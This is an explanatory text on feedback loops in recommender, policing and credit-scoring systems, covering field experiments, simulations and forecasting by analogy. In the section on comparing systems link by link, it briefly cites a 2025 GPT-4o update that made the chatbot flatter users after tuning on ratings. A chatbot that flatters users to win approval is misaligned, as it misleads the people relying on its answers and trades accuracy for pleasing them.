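In the 2000s, many people expected recommenders to help shoppers move from hits to obscure products. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argued that collaborative filters, a common design, could instead steer them toward hits. These filters recommend what similar customers bought, so they cannot recommend a product that hardly anyone has bought yet.

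An urn model similar to the one for police patrols can describe a shop that sells a white product and a black one. Without advice, a customer chooses white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore p(1 − r) + r when white is ahead and p(1 − r) when it is behind. For p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, these chances are 85% and 35%. White's market share eventually settles at 85% in about 73% of runs and at 35% in the rest. A product that most customers prefer can thus end up with the smaller market share because of a few early sales.

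Fleder and Hosanagar tested more realistic recommenders by simulating 50 consumers and 50 products on a map, where a short distance meant a good match. Consumers initially knew most of the mainstream products and a few close to their own tastes. A recommendation made a consumer permanently aware of a product and briefly more likely to buy it. One recommender suggested the most popular product among similar consumers. Another did the same but gave less weight to products popular with everyone. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are, from 0 if all products sell equally to nearly 1 if a few products account for almost all sales.

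| Average over 1,000 simulations | No recommender | Basic recommender | Recommender that discounts popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Both recommenders made sales more concentrated on average, although the one that discounted popularity made them less concentrated in 17% of runs. People were forecast to learn about more products under both designs, but to buy a wider variety only when the recommender discounted popularity. However, either recommender would reduce concentration if it replaced a list of the five best sellers, which produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85.

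### The retailer's experiment

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the forecast with data from the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer randomly divided 1,138,238 users into three groups. About 12% saw products that buyers of the current item had also purchased, 11% saw products that people who viewed the item had also viewed, and 77% saw no recommendations.

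Sales became more concentrated under both recommenders, as the simulation had predicted. With purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five subcategories' share rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. Niche products sold more than before, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share.

The predicted size of the effect was also roughly right. Averaged over the retailer's 16 product categories, the Gini coefficient of purchases was about 0.07 higher with purchase-based recommendations and 0.04 higher with view-based ones. In the simulation, the basic recommender raised the coefficient by 0.09. The agreement may be partly luck, because the simulation measured concentration across individual products and the retailer's figures measure it across subcategories. The test was also not fully independent, because Hosanagar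 worked on both the forecast and the test.

Lee and Hosanagar found no consistent change across categories in the variety of each person's purchases. For films, customers bought from more genres while total sales became more concentrated in a few, as the simulation had suggested was possible. Data for the other categories were limited. Only 16,774 users bought anything in the two weeks, and most of them bought a single item, which reveals little about the variety of a person's purchases.

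The experiment also provides little evidence about the strength of the feedback loop. The retailer retrained its recommenders every three days, or about four times during the test, but on data from the whole website. Since most users saw no recommendations, their behaviour diluted any influence the recommenders had on the new training data. The measured rise in concentration is therefore mostly the direct effect of showing recommendations. After a full launch, nearly all new data would come from users who had seen recommendations, and concentration could grow further.

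### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the reverse pattern on Spotify. For two weeks in April and May 2019, 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify saw a row of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. One randomly chosen group received suggestions based mainly on their music listening, while the other received the most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

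Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.9% but narrowed what individuals listened to. They measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all of a person's streams fall into one category and 0.69 if they are split evenly between two. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Personalisation also attracted listeners who would otherwise have streamed nothing, which could bias this comparison, but the reduction was almost the same, at 11.3%, when estimated only for people who would have listened under either system. Listeners also became less alike, as a measure of the differences between them rose by 6.0%.

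Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with the retailer's results to differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity. The comparison groups may also matter, since the retailer's saw no recommendations and Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation had predicted that replacing a best-seller list would spread sales more widely, so the two experiments may conflict less than they seem to.

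The Spotify experiment also offers some evidence on whether recommendations change what people seek out on their own. Personalisation increased podcast streams from other parts of the app by 10.5%, and variety there was 3.3% lower among those who listened. These effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared, so two weeks of exposure did not seem to create lasting habits.

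Longer exposure could have different effects. Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during the test, and the row of suggestions disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast, so the experiment contained no retraining loop. A sampling loop could also be too slow to appear in two weeks. Holtz and colleagues cite observational research on Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service. If narrower listening causes people to leave, a recommender chosen for its effect on two weeks of streaming could gradually lose users.

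### Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Several other experiments tested whether recommendations change political opinions. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election on 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw posts in chronological order, while the others kept the usual algorithmic feed.

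People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but showed no significant change in political polarisation or knowledge. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not detectably change.

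One dispute about the main experiment is which algorithm it tested. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) points out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The usual feed in the experiment was therefore not the one people saw in ordinary months.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the influence of YouTube's recommendations from users' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their bots (automated accounts) first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would give them similar recommendations. One bot then watched the videos the person went on to choose, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. If the recommender pulled people towards partisan videos,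 the bots that followed it should have watched more of them than the person did.

On average, the bots ended up with less partisan content, and the difference was greatest for people who watched a lot of it. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video adjusted after about 30 videos, but the homepage changed more slowly. These results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. They also measure only exposure, because a bot has no opinions that the videos could change.

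Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied opinions directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they showed some people a balanced mix of recommendations and others mostly one political side. The slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions. However, participants used the experimental site for a short time, rather than their own accounts over months.

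### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The 4,965 participants answered surveys before and after, according to Nature Asia (2026), and a browser extension collected the posts in their feeds.

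*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching participants from the chronological feed they had been using to the algorithmic feed made them more active on X and shifted some of their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The study found no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

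Participants who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept roughly the same opinions, so switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect of switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news media, and its users began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so users still saw those activists' posts after switching to it.

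Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026) describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed. The evidence is less direct than this wording suggests, because the experiment compared people who had been using different feeds before the study, rather than switching the same people to the algorithmic feed and then back. Those groups may have differed in other ways. Users who had seen the algorithmic feed for years may also have stopped responding to it long before the experiment.

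The result could still help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in opinions. Costa notes in *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that the Meta study examined what happens when the algorithm is turned off. If early exposure has a lasting effect, removing the algorithm later cannot reveal it. The platforms and years also differ, so this is only one possible explanation. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Twitter, now X, that found a similar slant in exposure. The personalised timeline amplified posts from mainstream right-wing parties more than posts from mainstream left-wing parties.

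The contrast between X and Spotify suggests that developers should look for changes that the product stores. The accounts users followed on X continued to affect their feeds after the algorithm was turned off, whereas the effects on Spotify faded once the personalised recommendations stopped. Such changes would also limit what a rollback can achieve, since restoring an old model does not restore users' old lists of followed accounts.

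### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The experiments above varied what users saw and left producers' incentives almost unchanged. The best evidence on how producers respond comes from Facebook's decision in January 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would prioritise posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and relatives, and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses.

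Mosseri warned publishers at the time that they might lose reach, video viewing time and visits to their websites, with the largest losses for pages whose posts drew few comments. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. Mosseri also anticipated some gaming, and wrote that Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

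The *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) later described internal documents that showed how the ranking worked. In an early version of the scoring system, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Four long comments outweighed 100 likes, even if all four were insults. A publisher could earn a high score by starting an argument without asking for comments, and a rule against engagement bait would not necessarily catch this.

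Some publishers noticed this within the year. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in late 2018 that divisive posts were doing unusually well, such as a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. He complained that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content or accept smaller audiences.

In a 2019 internal report, Facebook researchers wrote that political parties across Europe also believed the change had pushed them towards more negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the algorithm. Several parties told the researchers they worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

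These documents are good evidence that some producers knew about the incentive and responded to it, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. The 80% figure is one team's estimate about its own posts, and there was no comparison group of parties whose posts Facebook ranked under the old rules. Parties may also have become more negative for other reasons, such as approaching elections. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed.

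A user experiment would probably have missed the problem. If Facebook had tested the new ranking on 1% of users, parties would have kept writing for the other 99%. The test could have measured how users reacted to existing posts, but not which posts parties would write after a full launch. Peretti complained months after the change, and the report on parties came more than a year after it, but the longest experiment described here lasted three months. Before launch, Facebook could still have calculated which existing posts would gain the most under the new scores, and asked publishers and parties how they would respond.

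### The dispute over filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the narrow selection of information that a personalised system may show each person. Those who consider fears of filter bubbles overstated argue that people choose most partisan content themselves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' results support this view, since bots that followed the recommendations viewed less partisan content than real users chose. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims that algorithms cause polarisation now bears the burden of proof. If a few months of ordinary recommendations caused large changes in opinion, the Meta experiments should have detected them.

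Critics reply that the experiments were too short to observe a slow loop, and the arithmetic of gain supports them. Suppose that recommendations initially shift the share of people who hold some opinion by 0.5 percentage points, which is probably too little for any of these experiments to detect. The total shift would grow to only about 0.6 points with a gain of 0.2, but to 5 points, about the size of the effects on X, with a gain of 0.9. A null result after one round would be consistent with either case. But the critics haven't measured the gain either, so they have shown only that a large effect is possible.

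*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses records of Amazon purchases and music listening to simulate recommenders that are retrained periodically. At the end of the simulations, individuals' choices tended to be more varied in those where people followed recommendations more often. But when that rate was held fixed, variety per person fell over time under every recommender tested. A developer who looked only at the final results could conclude that the system broadens people's choices when it is actually narrowing them over time.

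The other main objection is that random assignment cannot isolate people who share a platform. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, note that the choices of people who receive recommendations also affect those in the control group. A user with a chronological feed still reads posts from friends whose feeds are algorithmic, and from publishers who write for the algorithm. Comparing the groups cancels out any effect they share equally. An experiment can therefore correctly find that changing one person's feed has little effect, even if changing everyone's feed would have a large one.

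The two sides therefore partly answer different questions. The experiments make it unlikely that a few months of typical recommendations greatly change the average user's political opinions. They provide much less evidence about a new user's first years on a platform, or about what publishers produce once a ranking rule applies to everyone. The Facebook documents give reason to take the effect on publishers seriously, but no experiment has yet measured it across a whole platform. Outside researchers could not easily run one. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that such studies need direct access to a platform's users and recommender, and that platforms restrict access to the results of their own tests.

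## Forecasting from earlier systems

The evidence from policing and recommender systems helps with a new product only if the product's feedback loop works in a similar way. A historical analogue is an earlier deployed system whose loop is similar enough to the expected one to inform a forecast. Systems that look different can have similar loops. For example, patrol software and video recommenders both get most of their new data from the places or videos they recommend.

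### Comparing systems link by link

A developer can treat the loop as a chain of links and look for a good match for each link, instead of one system that matches everywhere:

1. Break the planned system's loop into links: who creates the data, whether the developer learns the truth about cases the model passed over, how often the model retrains, who gains by adapting to it, and how fast people respond.
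2. Find several earlier systems that share some of these links.
3. Compare each one with the planned system, one link at a time.
4. Take over the direction of an effect only if the links that produced it match.
5. List the facts that would break the match, and check them before launch.

The cases a model does not select include streets without patrols, videos nobody saw, rejected loan applicants and answers a chatbot did not give.

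| Link | Patrol allocation | Video recommendation | Credit scoring | Chatbot tuned on user ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the data | Officers on patrol, and residents who report crimes | Viewers of the recommended videos | Borrowers who received a loan | Users who choose to rate an answer |
| Truth about cases passed over | Only if a resident reports the crime | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
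| Retraining | Daily in the Los Angeles trial | Unknown to outsiders | Varies by lender | When the developer prepares a new version |
| Who gains by adapting | Offenders who avoid patrols | Video producers | Applicants who can raise their score | Few users, but possibly publishers the chatbot quotes |
| Speed of response | Patrols move the same day | Viewers at once, producers over months | Up to two years before a default shows | Ratings within seconds, habits more slowly |

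Suppose a developer plans to tune a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The video recommender best matches the first two links, because people react to what the system shows them and the developer learns little about the alternatives. A recommender trained on clicks moves towards whatever people click on. By analogy, the chatbot should move towards answers that people like when they read them, whether or not the answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted this way in 2025, when an update made it flatter users, but a fitting analogue is easy to pick once the outcome is known.

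Credit scoring is a weaker match for the chatbot because lenders eventually learn whether their decision to lend was right, whereas a rating given seconds after medical advice comes too early to show whether the advice worked. Patrol allocation also differs from the chatbot because police receive reports from residents, which do not depend on where the model sends officers. In the Oakland simulation, these reports removed most of the error. The chatbot has no such independent source of data unless the developer creates one, for example by paying experts to check a random sample of answers.

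Users gain little by giving false ratings. But if the chatbot searches the web, publishers gain by writing pages for it to quote. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a better analogue for this effect on publishers than anything in the table. Video recommendation would no longer be a close match if most ratings came from paid experts, or if users rated answers days later, after acting on them.

### What the credit-scoring studies predict

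Credit scoring has the most developed forecasts of the four. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether lending rules meant to help a disadvantaged group would still look helpful after borrowers had repaid or defaulted. They compared a bank that only maximises profit with banks that also follow one of two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

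The model covers one round of lending. A borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ (rho) is the probability of repayment, the expected change in score is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive when ρ is above two thirds. The bank is more cautious, because a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns. If the cost is four times the profit, the bank breaks even at ρ = 0.8. An applicant with ρ = 0.75 would then gain 19 points on average from a loan that the bank would rather refuse, while one with ρ = 0.6 would lose 15. Lending below the bank's break-even point therefore raises a group's average score at first, and lowers it if the bank goes too far.

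Liu and colleagues modelled how lending rules change borrowers' credit scores, using 301,536 American scores from 2003. The model assumes that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, that defaulting lowers it by 150, and that a rejected applicant's score stays the same. When a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity led the bank to lend to so many Black applicants with a low chance of repaying that the group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent less overall and demographic parity did not lower the average. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity did not lower it in either case.

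D'Amour and colleagues later ran the lending problem for many rounds. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, reports that the equal-opportunity bank gave the disadvantaged group many more loans than the profit-maximising bank did, but left a wider gap in credit scores. Whether the group ends up worse off therefore depends on whether one counts loans or scores. In the one-round study, the two banks had produced similar score changes for Black borrowers.

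The longer simulation also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it overall. Suppose that in year 1 the bank approves 50% of the people in each group who would repay, and in year 2 it approves 90%. If group A has 100 such people in year 1 and 300 in year 2, the bank approves 320 of 400, or 80%. If group B has 300 in year 1 and 100 in year 2, it approves 240 of 400, or 60%.

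Other studies got different forecasts by changing other links. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people apply for loans less often after repeated rejections in their group. With an equal-opportunity lender, 15–26% of each group never received a loan and women gradually stopped applying. A lender that aimed for equal wealth served nearly everyone and earned two thirds of the maximum profit. However, a default in this simulator has no consequences for the borrower, so generous lending could not harm borrowers as it did in the 2018 model.

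*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) used the same kind of credit-score data and found that, once borrowers' scores had changed, a lender that gave fairness very little weight could have both higher losses and less fairness than one that gave it more. The weight needed to avoid this was larger when repayments raised scores more, relative to how much defaults lowered them. These results assume that rejecting an applicant costs the lender nothing. If the lender measures its performance by prediction errors instead, its performance can improve because borrowers have become less creditworthy.

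How approval affects borrowers' motivation is also unknown. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification? (2020)* simulated lending to its long-run equilibrium under different assumptions about how people respond. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, fairness rules help if approval mainly helps people improve, but need to be combined with other measures if approval mainly weakens the motivation to improve.

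None of these studies followed real borrowers after a lender changed its rule. Palit and colleagues explain that credit datasets are snapshots taken under one acceptance rule, so they don't show how applicants would respond to a different one. Missing data can also hide a problem completely. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels (2026)* notes that the equal-opportunity gap is always zero when a lender measures it only among accepted applicants. Everyone in that sample who repaid had, by definition, received a loan.

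### Experiments with structured analogies

People often forecast from whichever precedent comes to mind. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a more disciplined method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each. One group just chose an outcome. The other listed similar past cases, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each case's result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast.

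| Method | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Experts' own forecast after listing analogies | 94 | 42% |
| Outcome of the most similar analogy | 97 | 46% |
| Same rule, expert listed one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Same rule, expert listed two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Same rule, two or more and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

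Experts who used structured analogies were right more often than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right more often (73% against 57%). In the takeover, both groups did worse than chance.

In 22 cases, the experts' forecasts contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Only 25% of those forecasts were correct, while the mechanical rule would have got 45% right. A developer can guard against this by writing down which direction each analogue implies before making the overall forecast. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In a related study described in INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts were right in 28% of their high-confidence forecasts and 41% of their low-confidence ones.

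The gain from 32% to 46% rests on only eight conflicts, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who can recall several relevant cases may also forecast better for other reasons. Later tests also showed improvements, but of different sizes. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) reports an average gain in accuracy of 8.4% over unaided judgement.

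It is also unclear whether experts should work together. Collaboration did not help in the eight conflicts, but Nikolopoulos and colleagues measured a gain of 40.6% for groups that discussed the question and 22.3% for the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others' answers. *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects (2022)* also found that 55 "semi-experts" forecast better with analogies, and better still when they pooled their analogies in groups. These studies all covered events such as conflicts, epidemics and large projects. Feedback loops may be harder to forecast, because the outcome of an earlier loop is often unknown.

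### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting starts from a whole set of comparable past cases instead of the closest few. The forecaster first finds how the outcomes in the set were distributed, then adjusts for what is special about the new case.

Green and Armstrong retell a well-known example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was working with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli schools, and each member predicted that the proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such projects how similar teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The colleague also thought the present team was probably below average, and the project ended up taking eight years.

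That is a single anecdote, but a small experiment supports the same conclusion. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people in 1994 to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. The share who finished by their predicted date was twice as high among those who had first recalled similar tasks.

A reference class for feedback loops would consist of past launches, each with a measured gain. It would give a developer a range for the gain, which matters a great deal when the gain may be close to 1. No such public collection seems to exist. Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examine the loop itself rather than the one-way influence of recommendations on users.

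A company with many past launches could build a rough reference class from its own records. For each launch, it would compare the effect after two weeks with the effect after a year, preferably measuring both against a small group of users who kept the old system. If the later effect was usually twice the earlier one, a forecast that assumes no growth is probably too low. The comparison would still miss changes in what producers make.

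### Where analogies mislead

Relying on a single precedent is risky when it has not run for long. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after considering only the British port of Milford Haven, which it judged the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Likewise, a recommender that has caused no trouble in a three-month trial has not run long enough to show that a similar system would be safe.

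The published cases are also a poor sample of all systems. Researchers and journalists have more reason to study a product that seems to have done harm, and many of the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed focus on fairness problems. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems have a harmful loop, and that researchers study five of those 10 and three of the other 90. Harm then appears in 63% of the studies but only 10% of the systems. Counting published failures is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely a harmful loop is.

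Many of the best-known cases are themselves simulations. *FairSense (2025)*, a tool for simulating long-term fairness, compares its lending results with an earlier model by Liu and colleagues, and its policing results with one by Ensign and colleagues. Agreement between models can help find mistakes in the code, but it does not validate the results, because models that share an assumption about borrowers or patrols can all be wrong together.

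The same algorithm can drift in different directions in different places, as PredPol's did in the Oakland simulation and in the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues. A link-by-link comparison would have raised doubts about applying the Oakland result to Baltimore, because Oakland's drug records and Baltimore's records of all crimes differ in who creates them.

Defenders of analogies can accept all these limits and still argue that a precedent helps developers decide which feedback loop to test for. A lender cannot use the credit studies to predict how far scores will fall, but can learn from them to track defaults among borrowers just above the new threshold and the number of applications from each group. Both are easy to record from the first day. Without the precedent, a lender might track only repayment among accepted borrowers, which could stay high while rejected groups stopped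 applying. This argument seems right for loops that have occurred before, but it helps less with a new kind of product, where a developer may find no analogue because no one has faced the problem before.

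## Agent-based simulation of users and retraining

When no earlier system resembles the planned one, a developer can simulate the feedback loop instead. An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simulated individuals follow set rules and interact with the system repeatedly. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation of 50 online shoppers is a small example. A simulation can cover years of retraining in hours, and the developer can change one assumption at a time, which is rarely possible on a live platform. But simulated people only follow their rules, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether real people behave similarly.

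### The parts of a simulation

Most simulations of a retraining loop have six parts:

- The population is a set of users with tastes, habits or credit scores, which the developer either invents or takes from data. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, derived users' tastes from records of films, books and video games, including those of 47,899 people on the film site MovieLens.
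- The choice rule determines what a user does with the system's output, such as which of ten videos to watch.
- The effect on people determines how the output changes them. Their tastes may shift, or they may leave. In the simulation by Buhayh and colleagues, users consider switching to a rival recommender once their satisfaction falls below a threshold, which can create a sampling loop.
- The log holds whatever the developer would be able to observe, such as clicks but not tastes.
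- The retraining schedule sets how often the model learns from the log.
- The outcome measure turns each round into a number, such as the variety of videos that each person watches.

For a recommender, the parts fit together like this:

```
create users with tastes, and a catalogue of items
log   = choices from a start-up period with random recommendations
model = train(log)

for each round:
    for each user:
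        shown  = items that the model ranks highest for this user
        choice = choice_rule(user's tastes, shown)
        add (user, shown, choice) to log
        change the user's tastes, or remove the user
    if retraining is due:
        model = train(log)
    record the outcome measure
```

The same steps apply to a lender or a police department, with loans or patrols in place of recommendations. *Hidden Feedback Loops in Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a feedback loop in a system that predicts house prices.

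A developer can separate the retraining loop from the direct effect by running the simulation twice with the same users, once with regular retraining and once with the model frozen after its first training. Suppose viewing time rises by 10 minutes a week with the frozen model and eventually by 25 with retraining. If the linear rule from the first section holds, the total effect is a/(1 − g), so the gain g is 1 − 10/25 = 0.6.

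### Recommenders that make users more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) compares one round of training with many. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in every round. Each user got a fixed benefit, or utility, from consuming each item and on average knew about 98% of that utility in advance.

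In every round, each user picked the item with the highest score among those they had not yet consumed. An item's score was the utility the user knew about multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the recommended list. This factor is 1 for the top item and 0.16 for the tenth, so the tenth item needed 6.3 times the known utility of the top one to match its score. Since users already knew nearly everything about the items, the recommender influenced them mainly through the order of the list.

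Chaney and colleagues tested four common recommender designs, which ranked items by overall popularity, the item's attributes, what a user's friends had consumed, or patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorisation). They added a random recommender and an ideal one with access to every user's true utilities. Some similarity between users is desirable, because people with the same tastes should end up with the same items. The researchers therefore measured how much more alike users became than under the ideal recommender.

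The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, then measured the pair's overlap with the Jaccard index. This is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two users have each consumed ten items and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

When the model was trained once, after 50 start-up rounds, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then gradually returned to the ideal level. When the model was retrained every round after only ten start-up rounds, all four designs made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost the most utility also tended to have become the most like their nearest neighbour. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of retraining, because the repeatedly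 trained recommenders also started with less random data and ran for 40 more rounds.

The users' tastes never changed in this simulation, so it contains a model loop but no individual loop. Any effect of recommendations on what people want would be in addition to the effects simulated here.

### Reproducing the result

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) introduced T-RECS, a software package for building such simulations, and used it to repeat the study by Chaney and colleagues. They worked from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials for each recommender instead of the original ten. The results were similar in direction but did not match exactly. As in the original study, repeated training made users much more alike than training once did.

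To reproduce the original results, Lucherini and colleagues had to settle correctly several details that the original description left unclear. It did not say whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance or vanished from it. The length of a run was also ambiguous, because the text gives 1,000 time intervals but the training schedules add up to 100. The reproduction used 100. The team tried many versions and kept the one whose results came closest to the original. The reproduction therefore shows that a reasonable reading of the description gives the published result, but other reasonable readings did not give it as clearly.

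Differences of this kind are hard to trace because most researchers write their own software. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that 12 used code written for that study alone. The studies also had very little overlap in how they measured outcomes.

The package also made it easy to add creators, whose responses user experiments tend to miss. In a further simulation, creators made the new items, and after each round they shifted towards whichever of their own items users had just chosen. Every creator started with a broad range and narrowed it over time under every recommender, even the random one, so the narrowing doesn't require a recommender that learns. It follows from the rule for how creators adapt, which Lucherini and colleagues offer as only one possibility. Creators still narrowed more under the popularity and friend-based recommenders.

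Adding creators also exposed a weakness in the Jaccard index. If two users are each loyal to a different creator, and the two creators' work grows more alike, the users consume more similar content. But they still share no items, so the index stays at zero.

### Variety between runs and over time

The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on the comparison. They started from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, retraining them every month.

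For each choice, a user followed the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and picked one of its top 20 items. Otherwise, the user chose from a personal list made up of 40% items popular across all users, 40% the user's own favourites and 20% items the user had never tried. The adoption rates were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

At the end of the 24 months, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening much more evenly across artists. On Amazon the difference was small, and under some recommenders variety fell slightly at intermediate adoption rates. Because variety fell over time at every adoption rate, Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain is illusory.

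That conclusion goes too far. Variety also fell over time in the runs where nobody followed a recommendation, so the fall cannot be attributed to the recommender alone. A recommender's effect is the difference between runs with and without it at the same date. By that comparison, the simulated recommenders clearly increased individual variety on Last.fm and changed it little on Amazon.

The measure itself may explain part of the fall. Barlacchi and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient from the number of times a person had consumed each item, with a higher value meaning less variety. If these counts accumulate over a person's whole history, as the definition suggests, the coefficient can rise without any change in behaviour. For a customer who buys coffee and one new product every month, the coefficient is 0 after one month, when both counts are 1, but rises to 0.42 after 12 months and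 0.46 after 24.

The effect on the market as a whole depended heavily on the choice of recommender. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, most recommenders changed this coefficient only slightly. Simulating one recommender on one dataset could therefore give a poor forecast for another product.

### How FairSense explores uncertain assumptions

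A developer rarely knows how people will respond, so a simulation with one set of assumptions is a weak basis for a decision. *FairSense* (She, Biswas, Kästner and Kang) runs a simulation under many sets of assumptions and calculates which assumptions and design choices affect fairness most.

The developer supplies a fairness measure, a list of design options and a model of the environment. The environment model starts with a dataset that represents the population. A shift function then gives the probabilities of changes after each decision, such as how far a borrower's credit score might fall after a default. A second function draws the sample of people the system observes. If the developer is unsure of a value, the tool tries several.

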